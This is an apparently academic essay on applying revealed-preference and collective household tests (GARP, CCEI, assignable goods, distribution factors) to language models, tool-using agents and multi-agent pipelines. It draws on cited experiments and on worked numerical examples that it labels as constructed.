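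Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied language models that could call a web search or a calculator. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these were generally better than a model's own answer at predicting whether it needed the tool. A model's answers about what it would buy may therefore be a poor guide to what it needs or uses.

### Stated budgets

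Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo stated budgets. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two goods, and randomly drawn exchange rates determined how much of each good a point would buy. Each pair of goods was either two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model made 25 choices per run, in 100 runs for each pair. The table gives the average CCEI, where 1 is the best possible score.

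| Area | People | GPT | GPT, reversed price wording | GPT, menu of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each area had no GARP violations. Of the simulated buyers who chose at random, 99.9% violated GARP, so the budgets overlapped enough to expose inconsistent choices.

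But a high score doesn't show that a model took prices into account. The two-line program that always splits its budget equally would also get a perfect score. It buys less of a good when the price rises, but only because 50 points then buy fewer units. GPT seems to have done more than this. Chen and colleagues estimated a parameter for how readily GPT substitutes one good for another, and it was near 0.5 in all four areas. A fixed split corresponds to 0, so GPT must have moved points towards the cheaper good.

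The reversed wording gave the number of points per unit of a good, rather than the number of units per point. GPT could choose from the same bundles as before, but its choices became much less consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT may fall back on an equal split when the wording is unfamiliar, but this can't be the whole explanation, because an equal split of the points would have satisfied GARP under either wording. GPT may instead have treated the larger number as the better deal, which is right for units per point and wrong for points per unit. This would fit the social choices, where GPT tended to buy relatively more of a good when its relative price was higher.

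This kind of mistake is a serious problem for the household test. With three goods, buying heavily whichever good is expensive is the pattern that can rule out two efficient members, so a system that misreads the price list could look like an inefficient group. The same can happen if a system reads the prices correctly but treats them as hints about quality. It might assume that an expensive check is more thorough, and then a price change would alter its preferences as well as its budget.

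To guard against this, the experimenter can tell the system that the prices are random and describe exactly what each good does. They can also double the budget and every price in some rounds. This leaves the feasible set unchanged, so any systematic change in the system's choices must come from how it interprets the numbers.

Some newer models do about as well as GPT-3.5 did. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 on both. The two small models scored a little lower: 0.980 and 0.994 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.953 and 0.968 for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting all 25 rounds into one prompt or offering 21 options instead of a free choice lowered the small models' scores. Personas, including occupations, had no significant effect on any model's score, which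 is another reason to doubt the very low scores Wen reports for specialists.

Wang and colleagues discarded allocations that didn't add up to 100 and asked again until they had 25 valid answers. This hardly mattered in their experiment, because almost every answer was valid, but it could bias a test of a pipeline. If agents with conflicting aims are more likely to overspend, then discarding those rounds removes some of the evidence of conflict. An experimenter should at least report how many rounds they discarded. Asking for shares of the budget and calculating the quantities with ordinary code also helps.

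Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of choices, and also gives a reason to randomise prices. Suppose a buyer chooses (6,4) at prices (1,1) and (4,6) at prices (1,2). At the first prices, both bundles cost exactly 10. At the second, the buyer spent 16 when (6,4) would have cost 14. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the first budget even slightly makes (4,6) unaffordable and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1 despite the violation.

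Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions, each choice uses up its budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and budget of its own round. The last condition is a reason to start a new conversation for every round. Chen and colleagues sent all 25 rounds without interruption, and Wang and colleagues normally kept earlier rounds in the conversation. The models could therefore have imitated their previous answers and looked more consistent than they otherwise would have.

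Andrews also recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting contradictions across the descriptions as violations. That makes sense for judging whether a model is rational, but it would confuse the results of a household test, because a contradiction caused by wording is not evidence of several members. The wording should stay the same within each record, and the experimenter can repeat the whole test with another wording.

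As Andrews points out, more goods and more budgets would make GARP harder to satisfy, and both are easy to add when the subject is a language model. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP over all 50 rounds, and the average CCEI was 0.870. The people and the tasks differed from those in the GPT study, so the extra good and rounds may not explain all of the difference in results.

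A household test needs a third good, because totals for only two goods can never contradict the collective model. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used two goods, so even GPT's worst average, 0.698, is not evidence against two efficient members. Their experiments are still a useful guide to wording and format.

### Operating budgets

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents separate caps on searches and page visits. An agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 7.87 searches per question when each cap was 10, and 13.77 when each cap was 30. Raising both caps to 100 increased the average only to 14.24. At that level, the agent usually stopped before running out of searches, after concluding that it had an answer or was stuck.

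A limit that doesn't bind can make a system look perfectly consistent. An agent that makes 14 searches and one page visit whatever the prices are always satisfies GARP, because it chooses the same bundle every time. The analyst learns only that the limit allowed more than the agent would use.

Separate caps on searches and page visits are unsuitable even when they bind, because an agent can reach both limits without ever trading one against the other. But Liu and colleagues also calculate the cost of each run afterwards from the price of the tokens and the price of each call. This suggests a better design, in which the experimenter caps that total in advance and varies the prices of the calls.

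The agent also has to know its budget while it works. In a second version of the agent, Liu and colleagues added a note after every tool response with the number of calls used and remaining. With caps of 10, the agent then made 8.48 searches instead of 7.87 and 1.09 page visits instead of 0.60, and its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. To study limited budgets, Wu and colleagues instead let a model call a tool freely and then count only its first K calls. This is a reasonable way to measure how useful a model's calls are, but the model never faced the limit, so we can't tell from its calls what it would have given up.

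Tool calls may not be goods in the economist's sense. The test assumes that more of a good is always better, and that assumption fails if extra calls can do harm. Wu and colleagues had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answer 500 questions with and without a web search. It did well without the search on 150 of them, and searching made 48 of those answers worse. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026), which tests search agents at four budget levels, also concludes that more budget is not always better.

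One proposed solution is to sell the agent permits before it starts the task, which it can then use to make calls. An unused permit does no harm, so having more permits is never worse. The task still has to be hard enough that the agent wants more permits than its credit can buy. Otherwise, it will leave credit unspent.

Selling permits in advance also prevents what the agent learns during the task from affecting its choice of bundle. Agents normally make one call at a time and learn as they go. A lucky search may make ten planned code runs unnecessary, so the agent's total use reflects what it found as well as what it prefers. If it has to buy the whole bundle before it learns anything, the experimenter observes a single choice from a known set, as the theory assumes. The choice still has real consequences because the agent has to do the task with what it bought.

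### Nonlinear budgets

The real cost of an action such as a search often depends on what else the agent does, so it is not a fixed price times a quantity. Liu and colleagues note that model providers charge less for text the model has already processed in an earlier step, and that extra tool calls add text for the model to read.

Krishnamurthy presents a version of Afriat's theorem, due to Forges and Minelli, that covers such cases. For each observation k, the analyst needs a known function g_k that increases with the quantities. It is negative for bundles that leave some budget unspent, zero for bundles that use it up exactly and positive for bundles that are out of reach. The choices fit a single utility function exactly when there are utility levels U and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of observations,

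U_s − U_k ≤ λ_k g_k(q_s).

The cost difference in the original inequalities has become g_k(q_s), and the rest is the same.

This version also allows several limits at once. If an agent has 60 credits and 300 seconds, the analyst can take the larger of (credits used/60) and (seconds used/300) and subtract 1. The result is zero when the agent reaches one limit without exceeding the other, and positive when it exceeds either.

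Allowing nonlinear budgets has only a small drawback when testing for one decision maker. With fixed prices, choices that satisfy GARP always fit some concave utility function, meaning one with diminishing returns. With nonlinear budgets, the function that fits may not be concave, so the analyst can say less about the system's preferences.

A nonlinear budget weakens the collective test more than the test for one decision maker. The collective test divides the price of each good between the members, and there is no single price to divide when the price changes with the quantity. The analyst can still ask whether the group could have bought two other bundles together, but additional limits can change the answer. In the earlier example of a record that no two members could produce, the household could have bought (8,2,1) and (2,1,8) together for 43 out of its 45. If it could also buy no more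 than 8 units of any good, each bundle would still be possible, but the combined bundle (10,3,9) would not, and the argument against two members would fail. An experimenter who can choose should therefore use one linear budget and drop the separate cap on each tool.

### Menus

A feasible set doesn't have to involve money. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts GARP to surveys that models answer repeatedly, with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers each time. Other studies give models a short list of options.

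A choice from a list provides less information than a choice from a full budget line. Suppose an agent has 100 to spend at prices (1,1), the options go up in steps of 10, and the agent picks (70,30). In another round it picked (35,64), which would cost 99 at prices (1,1). If the agent could have chosen any bundle within the budget, picking (70,30) would have revealed a preference for it over (35,64). But no option on the list contains at least 35 of the first good and 64 of the second, so the agent may not have had the chance to choose anything as good as (35,64).

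The ordinary GARP test, when applied to such choices, can find violations that come from the list and not from the agent. This probably doesn't account for the whole fall in GPT's scores with 11 options, because GPT also chose the ends of the list much more often. How the options are presented can matter too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's scores for the option labels as utilities. It reports a clear difference between coherence about economic content and the ability to ignore irrelevant features. Experimenters should at least shuffle the options and their labels.

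Other menus contain whole products. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) tests the random utility model on choices that GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash make from 8,807 menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches.

Choices from menus like these can't rule out two members who choose efficiently and have to share whatever the system picks. If the members rank all 18 watches in opposite orders, any watch that is better for one is worse for the other, so every choice is efficient. Some set of utilities and Pareto weights can then explain any record of choices. To test the collective model, an experimenter needs goods that the system can combine and divide.

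### Expert capacity

Developers of mixture-of-experts models often limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. Suppose the model processes a batch of 1,024 tokens and sends each one to 2 of 8 experts. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert receives 256. Developers might set the limit 25% higher, at 320 tokens per expert. Tokens beyond that limit skip the expert or go to another.

Expert capacity is an engineering limit on the number of tokens per expert, not a budget over outcomes. An analyst wants to know how the system trades speed against accuracy, or searching against checking. Each expert has its own cap, so sending more tokens to one doesn't reduce the capacity left in the others. A batch may also contain tokens from several users, and then the feasible set for one user's request depends on the other users' requests.

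The rule that each token goes to exactly two experts looks more like a budget, because choosing one expert means leaving out another. But the rate of exchange is always one for one, and a fixed rate can't produce a GARP violation. An experimenter could vary the rate by subtracting a different amount from each expert's router score. But the goods would still be calls to experts, and there is little reason to think that anything in the model has preferences over those. Giving the whole model a stated or operating budget makes more sense.

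### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

When developers train a policy on rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With two rewards, training then maximises

R₁ + wR₂ − βD,

where R₁ and R₂ are the policy's average scores, and D measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β acts as a price on drift. Developers could instead set a maximum for D. Training could then reach only certain combinations of the two scores, so the maximum would be a budget over outcomes, which expert capacity is not.

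However, changing this maximum is not enough for a test. If the limit binds, the scores that a policy reaches with a drift of 10 are out of reach with a drift of 5. The choice under the smaller limit is therefore never revealed as preferred to the choice under the larger one, so no cycle of preferences can form. It is like giving a shopper more money without changing any prices. For a test, developers would have to make one reward harder to earn relative to the other, perhaps by changing the starting model or the training prompts. They would also have to estimate the drift needed for every relevant pair of scores, which is difficult when the outputs are long texts.

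Even then, the test would be about training, and each observation would require a complete training run. The developers choose w, and if they keep it fixed, the results should satisfy GARP. A violation would suggest that training did not reach its target. The penalty doesn't apply when the finished policy runs, so an analyst who wants to study the policy's choices has to give it a budget then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study has yet applied GARP directly to policies trained with methods that relax the usual assumptions about human preferences.

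### Three resources, three price lists and a spending cap

The following design is illustrative, and its purchases are invented. A pipeline must answer a research question that requires some data analysis. It can use search calls, code runs and checking passes, in which a second agent rereads the draft. Before starting, it receives a price list and spends up to 60 credits on permits for these resources, then works with only those permits. The experimenter repeats this with three price lists, using the same question and clearing the pipeline's memory each time. Each list makes one resource four times as expensive as the other two.

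Suppose the pipeline buys 12 search calls, 6 code runs and 6 checking passes under the first list. Under the second it buys 24, 7 and 8 of these, and under the third it buys 22, 18 and 5. The table shows what each bundle costs under each list, with actual purchases in bold.

| Prices of search, code, checking | Cost of (12,6,6) | Cost of (24,7,8) | Cost of (22,18,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1,1) | **60** | 111 | 111 |
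| (1,4,1) | 42 | **60** | 99 |
| (1,1,4) | 42 | 63 | **60** |

Each observation yields three of the nine comparisons that Hubner used for couples: one for each of the other two bundles alone, and one for both together.

Under the first list, both other bundles were too expensive, so the choice reveals no preference among the three. Under the second, the pipeline chose (24,7,8) when it could have bought (12,6,6) for 42, so it prefers (24,7,8) to (12,6,6). Under the third, its choice reveals a preference for (22,18,5) over (12,6,6), but not over (24,7,8), which would have cost 63, just over the cap. These preferences don't form a cycle, so one utility function can explain the record.

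Different purchases under the same price lists would lead to different conclusions. In each of the next three records, the pipeline buys one quantity of whichever resource is expensive and another quantity of each cheap one, and it always spends exactly 60.

| Expensive resource | Each cheap resource | Cost of either other bundle | Cost of both together | Fits one utility function | Fits two efficient members |
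|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 105 | 210 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 6 | 42 | 84 | No | Yes |
| 14 | 2 | 24 | 48 | No | No |

If a pipeline buys 12 of the expensive resource each time, its choices contradict each other, because it could always have had either of the other bundles for 42. Two members could still produce these choices if one gets everything under the first list, the other gets everything under the third, and they split the second bundle equally. Each half costs 30, so neither member could have afforded their other bundle, which would have cost 42.

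When the pipeline buys 14 of the expensive resource, it could always have bought both other bundles together and had 12 credits left. As in the earlier example, this rules out two efficient members if both value all the permits and neither minds what the other gets. A pipeline that buys less of whatever is expensive will pass both tests.

Each price list includes something that costs 1 credit, so the pipeline can always spend its last credit. Random prices such as 3.71 would avoid exact ties, as Andrews recommends, but whole calls would then rarely cost exactly 60 credits in total. The experimenter could avoid both problems by selling seconds of search, code execution and checking instead of whole calls.

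## Assignable goods: what can be traced to one component

In the design above, the experimenter sees only what the pipeline buys as a whole. A pipeline's logs can also record which agent made each call and how many tokens it used. If a resource benefits only the agent that uses it, the resource is an assignable good, and the experimenter can rule out every division of the totals that contradicts the logs. With fewer divisions left, a group is more likely to fail the test.

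In *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) extend their test of household totals to cases where the economist knows something about who consumed what. For each member and occasion, the economist records the amounts that the member certainly consumed and that benefited nobody else. When dividing the purchases, the economist must give each member at least these amounts but can divide the rest freely. With a family car, for example, the economist may be able to trace the drive to work to one person, but not the family outing. If the economist doesn't know who consumed anything, all the minimums are zero and the test is the same as the original.

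Their example has a wife, a husband, three goods and only two occasions.

| | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | (4,5,1) | (1,4,5) |
| Total purchase | (4,2,2) | (2,4,2) |
| Wife consumed at least | (3,0,0) | (0,1,1) |
| Husband consumed at least | (0,1,2) | (1,3,0) |

On the first occasion, the goods that certainly went to the wife cost 12. The most she can have had on the second occasion, after subtracting what the husband certainly consumed, is (1,1,2), which would have cost 11 at the first occasion's prices. She could have afforded it, so she reveals a strict preference for her first bundle. On the second occasion, the goods that certainly went to her cost 9. The most she can have had on the first occasion, (4,1,0), would have cost 8 at the second occasion's prices, so she also reveals a strict preference for her second bundle. Her choices therefore contradict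 each other however the economist divides the remaining goods.

In symbols, let a_s be the known amounts for one member on occasion s, b_s the known amounts for the other, and q_s the total. The first member reveals a preference for occasion s over occasion t whenever

p_s·a_s ≥ p_s·(q_t − b_t).

The left side is the least the member can have spent, and the right side is the most their part of the other purchase can have cost.

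Data from two occasions can never rule out two members if the economist sees only totals. In this example they do, because the economist can also assign some of the goods. One utility function could still explain the totals, which satisfy GARP because the household spent 28 on the first occasion, when the second bundle would have cost 30. A system can therefore pass the test for one decision maker and fail the test for two when some goods are assigned. The working paper also gives a record that does the opposite, failing GARP but fitting two members and their known consumption.

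### When all goods are private

If every good is private and the logs show which member received each unit, the split between members is already known. Each member's purchases must then satisfy GARP at the market prices, which are the same for everyone because nobody contributes to anyone else's consumption. A rejection is possible with only two goods and two occasions.

Suppose a planner makes the same two contradictory choices as the agent in an earlier example, buying (20,10) at prices (2,1) and (10,20) at prices (1,2). A reviewer buys (10,40) and then (40,10) at the same prices. The totals are (30,50) and (50,30). Each total cost 110 when the pipeline bought it and would have cost 130 at the other prices, so the totals satisfy GARP even though the planner's choices violate it.

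This version of the test reveals very little about cooperation. Two agents with separate budgets that never communicate would also pass if each were consistent. With private goods and common prices, neither agent's purchases can waste anything the other could have used. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also assumes that the observer sees every agent's strategy, but it lets each agent's utility depend on what the others do.

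If the logs cover only some of the goods, the analyst has to search over possible divisions of the rest, as when only totals are available. Chiappori's 1988 model of household labour supply is an example, with each member's leisure as the assigned good.

### One exclusive good per agent

An *exclusive good* is a good that only one member consumes, and having one for each agent can be enough to reject a record that would otherwise pass. In a constructed example, a pipeline produces software and a manual for it. One agent, the coder, has instructions only about the software, and another, the writer, has instructions only about the manual. The pipeline spends 60 credits on test runs for the coder, editing passes for the writer, and searches that either agent may use.

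| Prices of test runs, editing passes, searches | Purchase | Cost of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,4) | (2,2,14) | 30 |
| (4,4,1) | (7,7,4) | 30 |

These totals fail GARP, but without the logs they still fit two members.

The logs rule this out. On the second occasion, the coder's 7 test runs alone cost 28 credits. From the first purchase, the coder can have gained at most its 2 test runs and all 14 searches, which would have cost 8 + 14 = 22 credits at the same prices. So the coder was better off on the second occasion. The same numbers apply to the writer, so both agents preferred the second purchase. The pipeline could have made that purchase on the first occasion for half its budget, so the first purchase was inefficient, whether the agents divided the searches or shared them.

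### When logged use is not consumption

The agent that makes a call may not be the one that benefits from it. If two of the coder's seven test runs on the second occasion checked code samples for the manual, those runs belong to the writer. The coder's own runs then cost 20 credits, which is less than 22, so the coder no longer reveals a preference for the second occasion. The whole record is then consistent with two efficient members if the coder got all the searches on the first occasion and the writer got all of them on the second. Assigning those two runs to the coder would therefore produce a false rejection.

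Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a good to one member assumes the other doesn't care about it. In terms of personalised prices, the writer's price for the coder's test runs must be zero. This is a strong assumption for most pipelines. If a planner and a reviewer both have instructions to make the final answer correct, the planner's searches help the reviewer too. The answer is a public good, and so is any context that both agents read. The answer has no price of its own, so the analyst has to treat the resources that go into it as public. Exclusive goods are plausible mainly when agents have separate tasks, as the coder and the writer do.

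The test still works when one member cares about how well the other does by the other's own standards, because any outcome that is efficient for members who care in this way is also efficient for selfish ones (working paper, citing Chiappori's 1992 article). A writer that wants the coder to succeed therefore causes no difficulty, but a writer that wants the coder to test certain files does.

The problem is more basic in a mixture-of-experts model. An analyst can count exactly how many tokens each expert processed, but in household terms this measures work rather than consumption, because an expert doesn't benefit from processing tokens. Even if some groups of experts did qualify as members, they would all contribute to a single output, so the goods that affect it would be public.

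Household surveys also have to distinguish who pays for a good from who uses it. *Intrahousehold Allocation of Public and Private Goods and Poverty Measurement* (Palacios-Lopez, Gaddis and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of about 1,000 households in Bangladesh that asked what each person spent and, for many items, who used them. For tobacco, the survey recorded each person's use regardless of who had paid. A pipeline's logs could likewise record which agent requested a call, which agent made it, and which agents received the result.

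Receiving a result is different from benefiting from it, so an experimenter could run two further proposed checks. One is to hide the results of the coder's test runs from the writer and see whether the manual gets worse by the standard in the writer's instructions. The other is to give the writer its own credits, which it can spend on editing passes or on test runs for the coder. If it buys any test runs, its personalised price for them is probably above zero and the assignment is wrong. The experimenter would have to keep the writer from treating the offer as a hint that it should help.

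When a few calls are doubtful, the analyst can leave them unassigned. The known amounts are only minimums, so lowering them can weaken the test but can't cause a false rejection. If the record still fails the test, the rejection doesn't depend on the doubtful calls.

### When all goods are public

Several reward sources usually score the same output. Scoring doesn't use up the output, so each source in effect consumes the whole bundle. The analyst therefore knows every source's quantities and only has to search for a way to divide each market price into personalised prices under which every source satisfies GARP.

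This test can reject records that two members with private goods could have produced. In one of the earlier records, the pipeline buys 12 units of whichever resource costs 4 credits and 6 units of each resource that costs 1. Two members could have made those purchases if they can divide the bundles between them, but not if both consume everything.

To see why, suppose that two rewards score the bundles. At each price list, the pipeline could have bought either of the other bundles for 42 of its 60 credits. If both rewards had scored one of those at least as high as the bundle it bought, the purchase would have been inefficient. So for any two bundles, one reward must score the first higher and the other must score the second higher. The rewards therefore rank the three bundles in opposite orders, with the same bundle in the middle.

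Suppose this is the bundle with 12 code runs, which the pipeline bought when a code run cost 4 credits. One reward gives a higher score to the bundle with 12 searches. At that reward's personalised prices, the bundle with 12 searches must cost at least as much as the actual purchase, so a search must cost at least as much as a code run. The market price of a search is 1, so the reward's price for a code run is at most 1. The other reward gives a higher score to the bundle with 12 checking passes, and the same reasoning limits its price for a code run to 1. The two prices add up to at most 2, but they must add up to 4, the market price of a code run. The other bundles lead to the same contradiction.

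This argument follows Cherchye, De Rock and Platino (2010), in *Private versus public consumption within groups*, who apply it to purchases of 5 units of the expensive good and 2 of each cheap one. They also construct a record of four purchases that fits two members who share everything but not two who share nothing. An analyst can sometimes rule out one of these descriptions from totals alone. This result surprised them because Chiappori and Ekeland had found, using calculus, that totals can't distinguish public from private consumption.

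The result depends on diminishing returns. Without them, personalised prices that support an efficient choice may not exist. Cherchye and colleagues report that the difference between public and private goods can then no longer be tested. Economists routinely assume diminishing returns for people, but a learned reward may not have them. For example, it might give almost no credit for a proof until the last step is complete. In the all-public case, the test could then reject a policy that chose efficiently, because of the shape of the rewards.

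An analyst who has the reward functions can check efficiency more directly. Suppose that, at the policy's actual purchase, one more search would add 2 points to the first reward, one more code run would add 1, and one more checking pass would add 0, while each would add 1 point to the second reward. At prices (3,2,1), each item's gains to the two rewards sum to its price, so no small change within the budget could raise both rewards. At prices (1,2,1), the policy could give up one code run and buy two more searches. This would add about 3 points to the first reward and 1 to the second, so the purchase was inefficient.

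This check can reject efficiency with a single observation and doesn't require diminishing returns. It also works when a reward penalises one of the goods, because the analyst can use a negative number for that good. However, it only detects improvements from small changes, so a policy could pass even if a very different purchase would score higher on both rewards.

### Recovering the sharing rule

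If a record passes, the analyst may want to know how much of the budget went to each member. A member's share is the cost, at their personalised prices, of everything they consume. Like a Pareto weight, the share gives some indication of bargaining power, but it has the advantage of being in money or credits. Doubling all the numbers in one member's utility function changes the Pareto weight needed to explain a choice, but not the share.

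Exclusive goods limit what each member's share of the budget can be. A member's share is at least the cost of their own exclusive goods, and at most the whole budget minus the cost of the other member's exclusive goods. For example, the resources in the earlier record with 12 units of the expensive resource could instead be the coder's test runs, the writer's editing passes, and searches that the agents divide without recording how.

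| Prices of test runs, editing passes, searches | Purchase | Coder's share, from the logs alone |
|---|---|---|
| (4,1,1) | (12,6,6) | 48 to 54 |
| (1,4,1) | (6,12,6) | 6 to 12 |
| (1,1,4) | (6,6,12) | 6 to 54 |

From the logs, the analyst can tell that the coder got most of the budget on the first occasion and little on the second. The coder's share on the third is still unclear because the pipeline spent 48 of its 60 credits on searches. Without the logs, the analyst could not narrow down the coder's share on any occasion, because either agent could have received the whole budget.

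Revealed preference narrows this last range. On the first occasion, the coder's test runs alone cost 48 credits. The most it can have had on the third, 6 test runs and 12 searches, would have cost 36 at the first occasion's prices. The coder therefore preferred its part of the first purchase to its part of the third, so its share on the third occasion can't have been more than the first part would have cost then. That first part contained 12 test runs and at most 6 searches, so the coder's share was at most 12 + 24 = 36 credits. By the same reasoning, the writer preferred its part of the second purchase to its part of the third and had at most 36 credits on the third occasion, which leaves at least 24 for the coder. The range for the coder's share shrinks from 6–54 to 24–36 credits.

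The working paper shows that very narrow ranges are possible even if the economist can't assign any good to a particular member. In one example with three purchases, one member must have had nearly the whole budget on the first occasion, the other nearly all of it on the second, and each about half on the third. But the economist can't tell which member is which without another assumption. In a pipeline, the economist would learn that one agent dominated a purchase, but not whether it was the planner or the reviewer.

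With real data, assignable goods seem to matter a lot. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2012), in *Sharing rule identification for general collective consumption models*, calculated ranges for the wife's share in 865 observations of childless American couples in which both partners worked. They treated each partner's leisure as an exclusive good and counted its value, at that person's wage, in the household's budget. Leisure alone gave ranges that averaged 17.5 percentage points wide. Applying revealed preference to estimates of how couples respond to prices reduced the average width to about 10 or 11 points, depending on the estimation method. Adding Browning and Chiappori's calculus-based restriction reduced it to 3.4. When they allowed every good, including leisure, to be public or private, the ranges were generally too wide to be useful, probably because they had too little data.

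These ranges were fairly narrow from the start because leisure made up about five-sixths of the average budget, and only the remaining sixth could be divided in different ways. A pipeline that spends most of its credits on shared context would start with much wider ranges, and an experimenter would need more price variation to narrow them.

The choice of assignable good also matters. Palacios-Lopez and colleagues estimated shares from one assignable good at a time, using a more restrictive method that relies on how spending on the good changes with the household's total spending. They compared these estimates with their records of what each person consumed. Clothing gave the most reliable results for men, women and children, while food worked only for adults. Many goods gave good estimates for men, but the results for women and children depended more on the choice of good.

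An experimenter could make a similar comparison in a pipeline by calculating the range for the coder's share twice, first with test runs as its exclusive good and then with its private reasoning tokens. If the two ranges don't overlap, at least one of these resources probably benefits another agent too.

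## Distribution factors: what changes influence but not preferences

An analyst can use logs of who used what to narrow down how the members could have divided a purchase. The analyst can also use a distribution factor to shift the members' Pareto weights without changing preferences, prices or the budget, and see how the purchases respond.

The standard household example is who receives a payment. Suppose a government gives a family 100 a month. The family can afford the same things whether the money goes to the father or to the mother, so parents who act like a single person will buy the same things either way. If they buy more children's clothes when the mother gets the money, the unitary model is wrong. Economists call the hypothesis that only a family's total income matters "income pooling". *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori,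 2006) lists several studies that tested income pooling, all of which rejected it.

Many of those studies compared families in which the wife earned different shares of the income. But a wife who earns more may also work longer hours and have less time to cook, which would change what the family buys even if the couple had a single set of preferences. A payment that some mothers receive by chance avoids this problem.

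### A payment to mothers in rural Mexico

In 1997 Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying mothers in poor villages. Part of the payment depended on their children attending school, and the mothers also had to take young children to health centres and attend courses. The payments made up about 20% of the average recipient family's income. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in June 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until late 1999.

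Attanasio and Lechene (2013) use this lottery as a distribution factor in *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers*. The payment also made families richer, which would change their purchases under any theory. Attanasio and Lechene therefore estimate how families divide their food budget among five kinds of food, allowing for the size of that budget, local prices, schooling and family composition. If parents act like one person, living in an early village should make no difference to how they divide it.

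With the same food budget, families in the early villages spent 3.5 percentage points more of it on starches, 1.7 points less on fruit and vegetables, and 1.9 points less on meat, fish and dairy. Attanasio and Lechene take this as evidence against the unitary model.

The courses could have changed mothers' tastes as well as their influence. Attanasio and Lechene test this by looking at single mothers, who received the same payments and faced the same conditions but had no partner to bargain with. The programme had no significant effect on how they divided their food budgets. This suggests that the courses did not change tastes much, but only 6.5% of the families in the survey consisted of a woman and her children, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change.

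### Two factors and one weight

A single distribution factor can refute the unitary model, but testing the collective model takes at least two, because under that model the weights may respond to one factor in any way. Two factors can affect purchases only by moving the same weight, so the collective model predicts that the ratio of their effects is the same for every good.

A constructed example shows how this works. A planner and a reviewer share a budget Y, which they spend on search, code runs and checks. Both care about the final answer, so all three are public goods. The planner's utility is

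a₁ log q₁ + a₂ log q₂ + a₃ log q₃,

where q_i is the quantity of good i and the taste shares a_i add up to 1. The reviewer's utility has the same form, with taste shares b_i. Let m be the planner's weight and 1 − m the reviewer's. (In the earlier notation, where the first member's weight is 1 and the second's is μ, m equals 1/(1 + μ).) The pipeline then maximises the sum over all goods of

(m·a_i + (1−m)·b_i) log q_i.

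At the best purchase, the last credit spent on each good must add the same amount to this sum. Spending on good i is therefore proportional to the number in front of its logarithm. Those numbers add up to 1, so they are the shares of the budget, and the pipeline buys

q_i = (m·a_i + (1−m)·b_i)·Y/p_i.

Suppose the planner's taste shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reviewer's are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the budget is 100 and every price is 1. With equal weights, the pipeline buys (35,30,35). If the planner's weight rises to 0.7, it buys (45,30,25).

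Now let m depend on two distribution factors, z₁ and z₂. A small change in z₁ changes the purchase of good i by

(a_i − b_i)·(Y/p_i)·∂m/∂z₁,

where ∂m/∂z₁ is the rate at which the weight responds to z₁. The effect of z₂ has the same form, with ∂m/∂z₂ at the end. When the analyst divides one effect by the other, everything specific to the good cancels:

effect of z₁ on q_i / effect of z₂ on q_i = (∂m/∂z₁) / (∂m/∂z₂).

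The right side does not contain i, so the ratio must be the same for every good. If one factor raises m from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, the purchases change as follows.

| Setting | m | Search | Code runs | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.5 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| First factor | 0.7 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second factor | 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The first factor has twice the effect of the second on both search and checks. Neither affects code runs, because the two agents want the same amount of them. The ratio for code runs is therefore 0/0, and Bourguignon and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by requiring the first factor to affect every good. Code runs are still useful for the test, though. If the second factor had instead led the pipeline to buy (40,25,35), the number of code runs would have changed, and no change in the planner's weight m could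 explain that.

Logarithms simplify the example, but the argument doesn't need them. For any two members who choose efficiently, the purchase depends on the factors only through m, so the same cancellation follows from the chain rule. Bourguignon and colleagues also prove the converse. If the ratios agree, some pair of efficient members could have produced the purchases, at least for small changes in the factors.

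Another advantage of the test for AI systems is that it holds whether goods are private or public, and even if one member dislikes what another consumes. The price variation tests in earlier sections relied on the assumption that no member minds what the group buys, which looked doubtful for a policy whose rewards conflict.

The analyst still needs three goods. With only two, extra spending on one has to come out of the other, so each factor's two effects are equal and opposite in money terms and the ratios always agree.

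When a factor changes by a large amount, the relationship between m and the purchases may not be linear, so the ratios may differ even when the collective model is true. Bourguignon and colleagues give an equivalent condition that avoids this problem. If purchases of search always rise with m, each amount of search corresponds to one value of m, and so to one set of other purchases. Suppose the planner gains influence through one factor in one experiment and through a different factor in another. If the pipeline buys 45 units of search both times, it must also buy the same code runs and the same checks both times.

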